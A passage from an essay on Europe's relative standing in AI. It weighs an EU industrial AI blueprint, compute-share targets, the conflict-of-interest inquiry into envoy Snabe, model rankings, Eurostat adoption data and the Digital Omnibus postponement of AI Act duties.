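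He recommends simpler rules, faster certification, more investment, a European chip-design company, and European models for research, industry and cybersecurity. The priority sectors are health, transport, advanced manufacturing, food and farming, defence and space, and robotics. Moreno and Pedreño would find much of this familiar. But The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) notes that the plan is not binding. The Commission has yet to decide what to do with it. Von der Leyen conceded only that Europe was "perhaps" behind in building the most advanced models. She thought it was very well placed to use AI, and mentioned robots that weed French fields and a German project that tailors kidney cancer treatment to the patient.

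The hardest target is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5% to 15% by 2030. If world capacity doubled every year, it would be 16 times larger after four years, and Europe would need about 48 times its current capacity to triple its share. The same 15% appears in *Europe 2031* and in a strategy published in September by a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that this group gave Europe one year to act. Aghion won his Nobel prize for work on creative destruction, and Vestager imposed the Commission's large fines on Google, so concern about Europe's position now extends well beyond critics of regulation. Still, the deadlines are judgements about political urgency, and nobody has shown that acting after a particular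 month would be too late.

Snabe also has interests of his own. He chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which critics say had just helped to weaken the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*. The Commission replied that during his term he would suspend his work on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud (Agence Europe, *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place*, 2026). In September the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the appointment, after complaints from four organisations including Transparency International EU (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, 2026). Other evidence supports Snabe's view of Europe's position, but Siemens would also want the simpler rules he calls for.

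The evidence from AI models is bad for Europe. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). All three companies are American. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, began in London in 2010, when Britain was still in the EU, and Google bought it in 2014. That is the kind of loss Moreno and Pedreño have in mind when they write about companies that fail to grow in Europe. The sale took place four years before the GDPR applied.

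China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. When Amazon released an open model called Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was still ahead of it on two coding tests, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026). Europe was ahead of China in 2023, when Stanford University counted 61 notable AI models from the United States, 21 from the EU and 15 from China, according to figures García Mexía cites. For 2024 Stanford counted 40 American models, 15 Chinese and only three European. Such counts depend on what the researchers consider notable, but so large a fall is hard to dismiss. The AI Act is an unlikely explanation, because almost none of its duties applied in 2024.

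The main exception is Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023. In late October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters (The Next Web, October 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Size does not guarantee quality, and Large 4 has not displaced the American or Chinese leaders. But it shows that a European company can find the money, people and machines to train a very large model. It also gives European firms a local alternative if they lose access to foreign models, although one company is a weak basis for Europe's independence.

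The data on AI use are less gloomy. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of European companies with at least ten workers used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share ranged from about 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. This difference fits the double technology gap that Moreno and his colleagues described in 2022, and suggests that low adoption is as much a problem of particular countries as of Europe as a whole.

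Whether this amounts to decline depends on the comparison. The eurozone's economy still grew by about 1% a year over the past two decades, according to B.T., but the United States and China pulled ahead. Europe has also lost ground to both in frontier AI since the book came out, so "decline" fairly describes its relative position there. The word is much less fair to European companies' use of AI, which is growing quickly from a low level.

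The EU has meanwhile moved in the authors' direction on regulation. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as software that helps to choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. But the amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, so the EU is still making new rules for AI.

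Nobody can yet measure how the delay has affected innovation. The first of the old deadlines was six days away when the amendment took effect, so no company has had to operate under the high-risk duties. Many had probably already spent money preparing for them, and companies know the duties are still coming. The delay may help them prepare, but it gives investors little reason to treat Europe as a lightly regulated market.
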